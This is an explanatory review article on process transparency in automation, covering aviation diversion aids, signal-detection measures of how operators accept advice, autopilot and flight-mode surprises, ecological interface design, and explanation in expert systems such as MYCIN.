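# Process transparency: showing people how automation and AI advisers reach their results

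## What process transparency means and how to tell whether it works

Process transparency means showing people how an automated system reaches a result, including the data it takes in, the rules and steps it applies, the plans it generates and the intermediate states it passes through. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea from the 1980s on for pilots, control-room crews and technicians. Designers have since applied it to machine-learned advice, language models that write out intermediate steps, and software agents that log their actions. People who are responsible for an outcome but see only the system's result can only accept or reject it. Seeing the process might help them catch a mistake, but a display of careful-looking steps can also make them more willing to accept the result, even if it is wrong.

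### One recommendation, four displays

In a diversion, pilots have to choose a new destination airport because of a problem such as bad weather, a technical fault or a sick passenger. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes diversions as rare but costly, and today's tools for handling them as cumbersome and poorly integrated. That makes diversions a natural case for testing computer advice. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) gave 12 commercial pilots simulated advice from NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, a program that ranks runways by the risk of reaching and landing on them.

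In an invented case in the same setting, an airliner is flying from Denver to San Francisco when a passenger shows signs of a heart attack. Snow has closed Denver's airport since the plane left. A program on the flight deck advises the crew to divert to Pueblo, Colorado.

The most basic display shows the captain only "Divert to Pueblo." The captain can either follow that instruction or work out where to divert from the charts and weather reports.

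A second display adds "90% confident". If the figure is honest, about nine in ten such recommendations are right, but the captain still has no way to see whether this is the tenth. A confidence figure can help all the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows with a mathematical model that its value depends on how well it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so that a less accurate AI with well-sorted figures may serve a person better than a more accurate one with badly sorted figures. A program that prints 90% on every flight helps nobody pick out the bad advice. (NASA's planner displayed a different kind of number, such as a "34% chance" of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. That is a forecast about the landing rather than a grade for the advice.)

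A third display adds a reason: "Pueblo has a long runway and light winds." This is a post hoc explanation, because separate software wrote it after the program had made its choice. Both facts may be true even if neither affected the ranking.

The fourth display records the program's work. It lists the weather reports with their times, the runway lengths, the distances and the state of the aircraft. It also shows the limits the program applied, including a maximum crosswind, and the airports it ruled out. The program ruled out Colorado Springs because a 50-minute-old report put the crosswind over the limit. The captain checks the latest report and finds the wind back within limits, and also notices that nothing in the list concerns the passenger or hospitals. The program ranked the airports correctly on the data it had, but its advice is still wrong for this flight.

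That gap is realistic. In three of Ho and colleagues' six scenarios, including a medical emergency, the pilots had relevant information that the planner lacked. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays mark which data both the person and the machine have, which only one of them has, and which neither has.

Human-factors researchers often sort information about automation into purpose, process and performance. Here, only the record shows process. "Pueblo" is the output, and the 90% summarises expected reliability over many cases. The program's designers built it to minimise the risk of the flight and the landing, not to get a patient to a cardiologist. A crew that knew this purpose might have guessed that hospitals were missing, so it is well worth disclosing, but it is the same on every flight and would not reveal the stale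 wind report on this one. The post hoc reason looks like process, but it may lack faithfulness, meaning a match between the displayed process and the one that produced the result.

Experiments rarely separate these categories clearly. In the NASA experiment, every version of the display, including the baseline, gave pilots the weather, runway and distance data. Some versions added the planner's risk figure, and some of those also gave its reasons. A finding about "low" and "high" transparency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the low version left out.

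### Seeing into and seeing through

Engineers use "transparency" in two senses that contradict each other. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the nuclear power industry, calls them seeing-into and seeing-through. Seeing-into transparency means that the operator can observe the automation's responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings and effects. Seeing-through transparency means that the technology works so unobtrusively that the operator does not notice it, as when a person steering a remote machine feels in direct contact with the task.

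Hiding the automation is sometimes the better design. Electronic stability control in cars compensates for lost traction during braking and steering without notifying the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. They see little technical basis for displaying its workings, and they warn that a radical "seeing-into" approach would almost certainly overload operators with information. Hiding the automation depends on the function working reliably without human intervention. A person who may have to take over needs to see what the automation is doing.

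The same report suggests "apparency", a term from 1978, for the seeing-into sense, though later work has mostly kept "transparency". Process transparency is the part of seeing-into transparency that concerns how a result was reached. Being unable to see inside an unexplained machine-learned model does not make the model transparent in the seeing-through sense. Such a model is usually opaque because it is complex, whereas seeing-through transparency can be a deliberate design choice.

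### The operator as a filter

The captain in the diversion case is an operator, the person who supervises an automated system or acts on its advice, and who answers for the outcome. The program is a decision aid because it gives advice and a person decides. Reliance means acting on what the automation does or advises. Zhang and colleagues use "overreliance" for relying on an AI to one's disadvantage, and "underreliance" for rejecting it when relying on it would have been better. Older papers call these errors misuse and disuse.

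Displays also affect the operator's situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022) applies the standard three-level definition by human-factors researcher Mica Endsley to diversions. At the three levels, the captain might notice the wind report, understand that it rules out a runway, and foresee that the snow will reach the next airport first. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and experimenters often measure it by asking people to rate it on a scale. A full record of the program's reasoning could improve the captain's situation awareness but still fail if reading it takes more attention than the captain can spare in an emergency.

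What the operator does with the advice decides the outcome. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, described a typical computer consultant of the period. Its designers had put all their effort into making the machine usually right, which left the person to feed in data and filter out bad solutions. Woods found that very little was known about how well people do this filtering, or how their performance varies with their expertise and with the type and depth of explanation. He argued for judging the person and the machine together, as a joint cognitive system, which ought to perform better than either could alone. By that standard, a design in which the person approves the machine's output without checking it is poor, even if the machine is usually right.

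A footnote in the same article points to a way of measuring the filter, signal detection theory. Psychologists use the theory wherever someone has to pick out a signal from noise. Applied to advice, it goes like this. Each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The operator accepts everything that looks better than some threshold. Two separate quantities then describe the operator's behaviour. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes, in units of their spread. The acceptance threshold, written c, is where the operator draws the line. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas, which for advice become:

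d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. The operator leans towards accepting advice if c is negative and towards refusing it if c is positive.

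### A worked example

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. When the operator rejects a recommendation, the operator's own choice is right 70% of the time. When the aid doesn't show its process, the operator accepts 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. The accepted advice yields 72 correct decisions. The operator rejects 8 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, and gets 70% of those 12 cases right, which adds 8.4 for a total of 80.4. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions, so the operator's supervision adds only 0.4 per hundred.

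Now compare two new displays. One exposes the aid's errors. The other is merely persuasive.

| Invented example | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions per 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No process display | 90% | 80% | 80.4 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Error-exposing display | 90% | 40% | 86.0 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Persuasive display | 98% | 95% | 80.2 | 0.41 | −1.85 |

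With the error-exposing display, the operator rejects 12 wrong recommendations instead of 4 and makes the correct decision in 70% of the extra eight cases. The persuasive display makes the operator accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. Sensitivity barely changes, and the total number of correct decisions falls slightly. Adjusting the threshold could not have raised that total much, because at a d′ of 0.44 even the best threshold gives only about 80.4 correct decisions, whereas a perfect filter would give 94.

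Shifting the threshold can sometimes help. A warier operator with the same sensitivity, who accepts half of the right advice and a third of the wrong, scores about 77.4 and would gain three correct decisions by agreeing more often. Real advice-takers can be like this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When people first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so the sensitivity is close to that of the invented operator, but the threshold is on the other side. (The comparison is loose because the rates leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start.) In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right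 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so a display that only persuaded people to accept more advice would have done some good.

The example also treats all errors as equally serious, which no airline would do. Where accepting a bad recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a good one, the operator should require more evidence before accepting a recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore describes overreliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. The paper also addresses a problem with calculating z. Tests often contain only a few errors, so a careful person may catch every one, and z of 0% or 100% is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count before computing the rates.

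### Why trust ratings miss the difference

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) lists what designers hope to get from transparency: more effective reliance, more appropriate trust, better understanding and greater user satisfaction. Questionnaires are the easiest way to look for these benefits, but they cannot distinguish between the two displays in the table. An operator who accepts nearly everything the persuasive display recommends will probably report high trust. An operator with the error-exposing display may also report high trust because the aid's mistakes are easy to catch, or may report less after watching it fail. A trust score rates the aid as a whole, while the displays differ most in the 20 cases where the aid is wrong. The operator accepts 19 of those wrong recommendations with the persuasive display and 8 with the error-exposing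 one.

In a second NASA experiment, reported in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016), 12 airline pilots rerouted aircraft from a simulated ground station using a successor to the landing planner. As the display added a success probability and then reasons, pilots trusted the planner more and checked its advice less. They opened the underlying weather data or approach charts 62 to 65% of the time with the bare recommendation, and 28 to 44% of the time with the fuller displays. They may have had good grounds to check less, or they might have accepted a bad diversion. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the planner always recommended the best option its own risk calculation could find. Pilots had no wrong advice to catch, so their sensitivity to it could not be measured.

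Trust ratings are not even a reliable guide to acceptance. In two experiments reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with help from an imperfect aid. Their trust in the aid correlated only weakly with how often they followed it. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found no significant correlation between the two across individuals.

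Measuring both kinds of acceptance directly gives a more useful picture. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with help from an aid that was wrong a quarter of the time. The fuller display included a chart of how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had left rain out, the rain symbol was missing, so an attentive student could see the error.

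About half of the students also saw a label that described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The label changed their threshold for agreeing with the aid and little else. On high-confidence missions, the students were more inclined to agree (c of −0.53, against −0.23 on the others) and rejected 64% of the wrong advice, against 74%. Their sensitivity did not differ reliably.

The process display raised sensitivity. Among students who saw no confidence label, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a d′ of 1.79 with the sparse display and 2.18 with the full one. Trust rose as well. But nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from accepting good advice more often, up from 85% to 91%. The students rejected 72% of the wrong advice with the sparse display and 73% with the full one. They had become better at telling right advice from wrong but also readier to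 agree, and on the wrong advice the two changes cancelled out. An operator's d′ can therefore rise while just as many errors get through, so a trial needs to report the acceptance rates for both good and wrong advice alongside d′.

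## Cockpits and control rooms: automation that worked in silence, 1980 to 2004

Pilots and plant operators faced the problem of hidden machine activity well before anyone measured how people accept or reject advice. Most of their automation gave no advice, although expert systems, which did, were arriving in the same years. An autopilot flew the aircraft or a computer ran the plant, and the operator had to decide whether to leave it alone or take over. In this setting, overreliance means leaving the automation in charge after it can no longer handle the situation. To avoid that, the operator has to notice the trouble in time, which is hard when the automation compensates so smoothly that there are few signs of it.

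### The work that automation leaves behind

Engineers used to divide work between people and machines with lists of what each does better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that such lists can't work, because automation changes the work that remains and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA stands for "men are better at".)

The classic account of that change is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators watch the automation and take over when it fails.

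Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while novices made it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. If the process swings, the operator can't easily tell whether a plant fault or the last correction caused it. Operators also need time to build up a picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time, and probably faces an unusual fault as well.

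Monitoring an automated system is harder than it sounds. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

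Bainbridge's more serious irony is that operators must supervise computer decisions they are poorly equipped to check. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, the operator's judgement is a poor check on those decisions.

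Bainbridge's answer in the paper comes close to process transparency. She wrote that where operators must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement starts. This requirement constrains the computation as well as the display, and may reduce performance. It may also fail to help operators. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

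*Ironies of Automation* draws its argument from scattered studies and does not test whether operators supervise automation better when they can follow its decisions. Its most influential idea for later work on transparency may be a passing remark about failures. Automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

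### The autopilot that reached its limit

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, built a whole argument on that mechanism. (The Royal Society published the paper in 1990.) One of its cases is a China Airlines 747 that nearly crashed in the Pacific in 1985. As Norman tells it, events ran in this order:

1. The outer engine on the right wing slowly lost power.
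2. The stronger thrust on the left would have swung the nose to the right.
3. The autopilot turned the control wheel to counter the swing, and the aircraft stayed steady.
4. The autopilot went on compensating, so the crew still had a stable aircraft.
5. The autopilot reached the largest correction it could make and could no longer hold the aircraft.
6. The 747 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, severely damaged. They had not had enough time to work out the cause.

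Some invented figures illustrate what the crew was missing. Suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a growing fault requires one more degree of correction every minute. The autopilot has used half its range after ten minutes and all of it after twenty, but the heading and bank angle hardly change during that time. The crew could not detect the fault from the flight instruments until about minute 20. With a display of the correction and its limit, they could detect it within the first few minutes and spend the rest looking for the cause.

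Norman argues that the autopilot's silence was to blame, not automation itself. When a captain hands control to a first officer who flies by hand, this is also a kind of automation from the captain's seat, since someone else is doing the work. But a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel, as the autopilot did without comment, would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for a reason.

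Another of Norman's cases involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had remarked that the approach was too low, and the captain did not answer. The captain hardly ever answered, so the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, or possibly dead. Norman's diagnosis for both the 747 and the commuter aircraft is that the people who had to step in weren't getting continual feedback from whoever, or whatever, was flying.

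He suggests that designers leave this feedback out partly because the automation works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level has finished once it does so. Only the person who may have to take over needs to know how hard the device is working.

Norman acknowledges that the information was available to the pilots, because autopilots of this type physically turn the control wheel in front of them. In a fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA in 1987, the wheel had slowly turned to the right as one wing grew lighter. Nobody noticed until the second officer saw the fuel in one tank dropping when the engines should have been drawing from another. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, then saw the wheel. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance and started to roll. Norman later took part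 in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel, although he had read the report of the real incident.

So exposing a process is not enough if people can easily overlook the sign of it. Alarms are the usual remedy, but Norman thought the cockpits of the time already had too many, each set off by a single threshold. A programmer could easily write a monitor for excessive wheel movement, but the next fault would involve some other system. He wanted something like the talk of a good crew, informative without nagging, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. His argument is persuasive, but it rests on a thought experiment. Bainbridge's vigilance problem also remains. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman called automation most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent.

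### Pilots and their flight modes

The autopilot in Norman's cases was doing one simple thing that a single number could have described. The flight management systems that airlines introduced in the 1980s were harder to follow. Pilots enter a route with altitudes and speeds, and the system can fly most of it. It works in modes, which determine which target the system tracks and whether it uses the engines or raises and lowers the nose to do so. Pilots select modes, but the system also switches modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or gets too fast or too slow. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it will make the aircraft do and when it will change.

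Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots manage this on the Boeing 737-300. They started from a survey of Boeing 757 pilots by the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener. About 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. According to Wiener, the most common questions in these cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

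Sarter and Woods sent their own questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe such surprises. They got 135 replies. The pilots described 28 cases of mode changes that they had not commanded, and 38 problems with the logic of the vertical navigation mode, which calculates the descent. In 25 of those 38, pilots could not picture the path that the system had worked out. (Another 54 reports were about rejected data entries and had more to do with mismatched software versions than with hidden activity.)

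One crew passed the point where the descent should have begun, but the aircraft did not descend. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. While they worked this out, the aircraft slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the system took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

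Only 15% of the pilots replied to the survey, so we can't estimate from it how common such events were, but it did supply material for an experiment. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300, and six were near the end of their training for it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about what the automation would do in less ordinary situations.

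| What Sarter and Woods asked | Pilots with a full answer, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 |
| Which two throttle-mode indications appear during the takeoff run | 5 |
| At what altitude the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode once it is locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 |

During takeoff, the automatic throttles push the levers towards takeoff thrust at speeds below 64 knots. If a pilot aborts by pulling the levers back without disconnecting the system, they move forward again when the aircraft is supposed to be stopping. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out the disconnection. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for. The pilots described the abort rather than performing it, and some said they would have held the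 levers back by hand. The researchers doubted that, since a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

The displays were part of the trouble. When the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, the pilots' main display marked the failure by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at it. Gaps in the pilots' knowledge also contributed. "I never knew that I did not know this," one remarked afterwards. The study cannot show how much each factor contributed, because every pilot used the same displays. Sarter and Woods thought that each made the other worse, because a pilot who gets little feedback after a surprise learns little from it and may never find out that there was something to learn.

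They also describe a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990, to which losing track of a mode contributed. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, this put the system into a mode called "open descent", which sets the engines to idle and holds the speed by lowering the nose, regardless of the altitude limits in the programmed route. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the idling engines to regain power, and the aircraft came down short of the runway.

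Reviewing this work in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) found that the risk of surprise was greatest when the automation acted without an immediate command, the user's understanding of it had gaps, and the feedback was weak. Crews mostly discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For example, they asked why the aircraft hadn't levelled off only after it had flown past the intended altitude. As in the 747 case, the machine's activity was displayed, but the crew learned about the problem from its consequences.

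A US Federal Aviation Administration review reached similar conclusions, though Woods and Sarter took part in it, so it was not independent confirmation. According to the journalist David Learmount, the review found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked, and it criticised both their training and the lack of regulatory guidance for cockpit design. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted an industry and government working group as saying that incident reports still showed crews struggling with the automation after a decade of major improvements in design and training.

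### Showing the plant: ecological interface design

Control-room researchers had meanwhile been working on a different display problem. A traditional panel has one indicator for each sensor, so the operator has to work out how the readings relate. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente proposed ecological interface design, which shows those relations on the screen. The designer first describes the plant at several levels: its purpose, the physical laws that limit it (such as the conservation of mass and energy), the functions that achieve its purpose, and the pumps, pipes and valves that perform those functions. The display then shows the goals, limits and flows at all these levels and how they connect. "Ecological" refers to the fit between people and the environment they work in.

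The main argument for the approach is that it can reveal faults nobody foresaw. Designers can write alarms and procedures only for faults they have thought of, but a display that tracks the water will show a loss from any leak, foreseen or not.

A water tank is enough to see how this works. Suppose that the tank should hold 600 litres. A pump delivers 300 litres a minute, the plant draws off 300, and a controller adjusts the pump to keep the level steady. The law that matters is the mass balance:

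change in volume per minute = inflow − outflow

Now a pipe below the tank starts to leak, and the leak grows by 5 litres a minute every minute. The controller raises the inflow to match. After four minutes the inflow is 320, the measured outflow is still 300, and the level gauge still reads 600. An operator who sees only the gauge has no sign of a fault. An ecological display might draw the inflow and the outflow as two bars, joined by a line whose slope gives the expected change in volume. The slope shows that the tank should be gaining 20 litres a minute. Since the level is flat, either 20 litres a minute are going somewhere else or one of the meters is wrong.

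If the pump can deliver at most 400 litres a minute, it reaches that limit after 20 minutes. The tank then empties faster and faster, losing 250 litres in the next ten minutes. The operator with the gauge sees a normal level for 20 minutes, followed by a sudden drop.

The mass balance reveals this fault without any information about the controller, but operators need that information to interpret other events. Suppose there is no leak and the level is falling by 100 litres a minute, with an inflow of 200 and an outflow of 300. The balance accounts for all the water, but the operator still can't tell whether a colleague has lowered the target to 400 litres or the controller has gone wrong.

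| Event | Level gauge | Mass-balance display | Display of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 20 litres a minute | Steady at 600 | 20 litres a minute unaccounted for | Target 600; pump has used 20 of its 100 litres a minute in reserve |
| A colleague lowers the target | Falling by 100 a minute | Balance holds | New target 400; inflow will return to 300 in two minutes |

Showing the plant's process is therefore different from showing the automation's process, though people often call both "transparency". The last column is process transparency in the strict sense. Where a computer does most of the controlling, operators are likely to need both kinds. They can spot a masked fault by comparing what the plant is doing with what it should be doing, but they need to see the controller's targets and plans to judge whether it is doing the right thing.

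Ecological displays also have practical limits. The tank needs a working meter on every flow, and a broken meter looks just like a leak. Bainbridge had raised doubts about this line of work in 1983, when Rasmussen was already proposing displays for different levels of abstraction. She wasn't sure that operators under time pressure could choose between many displays, and she wondered whether people would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. Most of the simulator trials needed to answer these doubts came later.

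### Observability and directability

By 2002 the cockpit research had produced two design requirements, which Christoffersen and Woods call observability and directability in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002). Automation is observable if users can see what it is doing, and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process it controls. It is directable if users can redirect it smoothly when they see a need to.

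Observability requires more than access to data. In the 737-300, all the information about the flight management system's state may have been available somewhere in the cockpit. But the active mode appeared on one display, the programmed route on another, some of the targets on a control panel and others several pages deep in a computer terminal. Sarter and Woods therefore described mode indications as a kind of raw data. The words "open descent" help only a pilot who remembers what that mode does with the engines and can work out what that means at the current height. Sarter and Woods wanted displays that would combine this information into one picture of what the automation had been doing, how it was now set up and what it would do next. On the approach to Bangalore, such a display might have shown a predicted path that met the ground before the runway.

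In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, with Woods and other colleagues, described the same needs in terms of teamwork. According to a later summary, *Ten challenges for making automation a 'team player' in joint human-agent activity* (2020), they asked for a basic agreement to work together, mutual predictability, directability, and common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that the partners share. The predictability requirement, which addresses Wiener's question "What will it do next?", matters because people can plan their own actions only if they know what the others will do. It is doubtful that a machine can really be party to an agreement, but a designer can work on the other three requirements without settling that.

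Seeing what the automation is doing does little good if the operator can't change it. One crew in Sarter and Woods's survey was on final approach, with the approach mode engaged, when air traffic control told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They knew which mode they were in and what they wanted instead, but neither the altitude mode nor the heading mode would engage when they tried them, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. Five other reports described the same problem. Turning everything off is a crude way to intervene because the pilots must take over the whole job at a busy moment, the kind of takeover Bainbridge had warned about. That is why Christoffersen and Woods ask for fluent redirection, which would let a pilot change one target and leave the rest of the automation running.

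People also have to feel entitled to intervene. After the Cape Cod crash, investigators cited an earlier simulator study by United Airlines in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control even though they had working controls in front of them.

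The opposite case, in which people can control a system but can't see what it is doing, is also dangerous. At Bangalore the system accepted the pilot's new altitude at once, but the pilot could not readily see that the same command, given so close to the old target altitude, would also bring the engines back to idle.

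## Expert systems that showed their rules, 1975 to 1999

Several medical advice programs of the 1970s let users ask why the program had done something, which pilots could not do when a flight management system changed modes. These programs were expert systems, which apply knowledge collected from human specialists, often as if-then rules. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that helped physicians identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN displayed its reasoning. Its developers built explanation into the original design to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive". Physicians could also use the explanation commands to catch MYCIN's mistakes, though this was not among those stated aims.

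### What WHY and HOW returned

MYCIN worked by asking the physician questions about the patient and the laboratory cultures. Instead of answering, the physician could type WHY. In one published consultation, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY brings up Rule 037, which in slightly simplified wording reads:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

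(Gram-negative refers to the result of a standard staining test. A facultative organism can grow with or without oxygen. The Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes *E. coli*.) The display lists the first three conditions as established and the fourth as open, so the physician can see that answering "no" will complete the rule.

If the physician types WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up one level in its reasoning and explains that it needs the organism's family because Rule 003 uses it to work out the species. The HOW command shows the reasoning below a conclusion. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism was facultative, the program cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

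The decimals are certainty factors, MYCIN's measure of how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The 0.8 in Rule 037 applies only if every condition is certain, and one of them is not. MYCIN multiplies the rule's figure by the certainty of the least certain condition, so the rule can contribute at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But the first display lists the oxygen finding under "already been established", next to facts that the physician had typed in. Users had to ask HOW to learn that it was an uncertain inference.

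These answers came from a record called the history tree. For each goal, MYCIN stored the questions it had asked, the rules it had tried and why any of them had failed. This let physicians ask about things the program had not done. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that the one relevant rule, number 033, required a round organism and that this one was a rod.

An expert system's rule trace is the list of rules it applied to reach a conclusion. MYCIN's was about as faithful as a displayed process can be, because the rule on the screen was a translation of the rule that had run. Programmers assembled every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so nobody had to write a separate explanation that might stop matching the code. The one weak point was the part of the program that decided which rules to try. It was not written in rules,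 and programmers built their own understanding of it into the routines that answered questions. If they had changed that part without updating the routines, the answers would have been wrong.

A trace like this can expose a bad inference. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes part of a meningitis consultation with MYCIN. The physician answers no to the question of whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weakened. MYCIN infers, with full certainty at each step, that the patient's immune system isn't suppressed and therefore that the patient has not received steroids. As a result, it skips the question about steroids and discards Rule 543, which would have pointed to *E. coli* and two other organisms.

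Suppose the physician had prescribed steroids but did not think of the patient as compromised. The final diagnosis would not reveal the mistake. If the physician asked afterwards whether MYCIN had considered steroids, the reply would show that it had treated them as absent, and two more questions would lead back to the answer that caused the error. But physicians who need reminding about steroids are less likely to think of asking.

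### What the rules left out

Clancey discovered these limits through teaching. He built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help them.

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain this reason and could only print the rule. Its trace therefore could not help a physician judge when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and discoloured teeth would be the lesser harm.

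The trace also made arbitrary ordering look like medical strategy. In the meningitis consultations, MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543, and rules were numbered in the order people had entered them. The order of conditions within a rule, however, often was meaningful. Rule 535 checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic. Several rules established that the infection was meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, which is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis. A student reading the trace could not tell which ordering was deliberate, because MYCIN stored both kinds simply as a sequence.

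Clancey found that the experts often did not have these reasons in mind. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that this clearly wasn't how they normally reached the conclusion. Experience had taught them to go directly from findings to conclusion. Years later, Clancey was somewhat embarrassed that he had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He thought he should have called it a representation of what Mycin's doctors knew.

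Even a false explanation can be useful. Medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research had discredited that explanation, but it still helped them remember the link.

As a remedy, Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN. It stored the hierarchy of diseases and general strategies, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, separately from the links between findings and diseases. This let the program display the strategy it was following. Disentangling the old rules took many hours of work with the people who had written them.

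At MIT, William Swartout ran into a similar problem with the Digitalis Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. It too could translate its code into English. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reproduces the program's account of how it handled myxedema, a thyroid condition. According to this account, the program added myxedema to one list, removed it from a second, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. The account is accurate, but most of it is bookkeeping that no physician would think about, and it leaves out the medical reason and any direct statement that the dose is being reduced. Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

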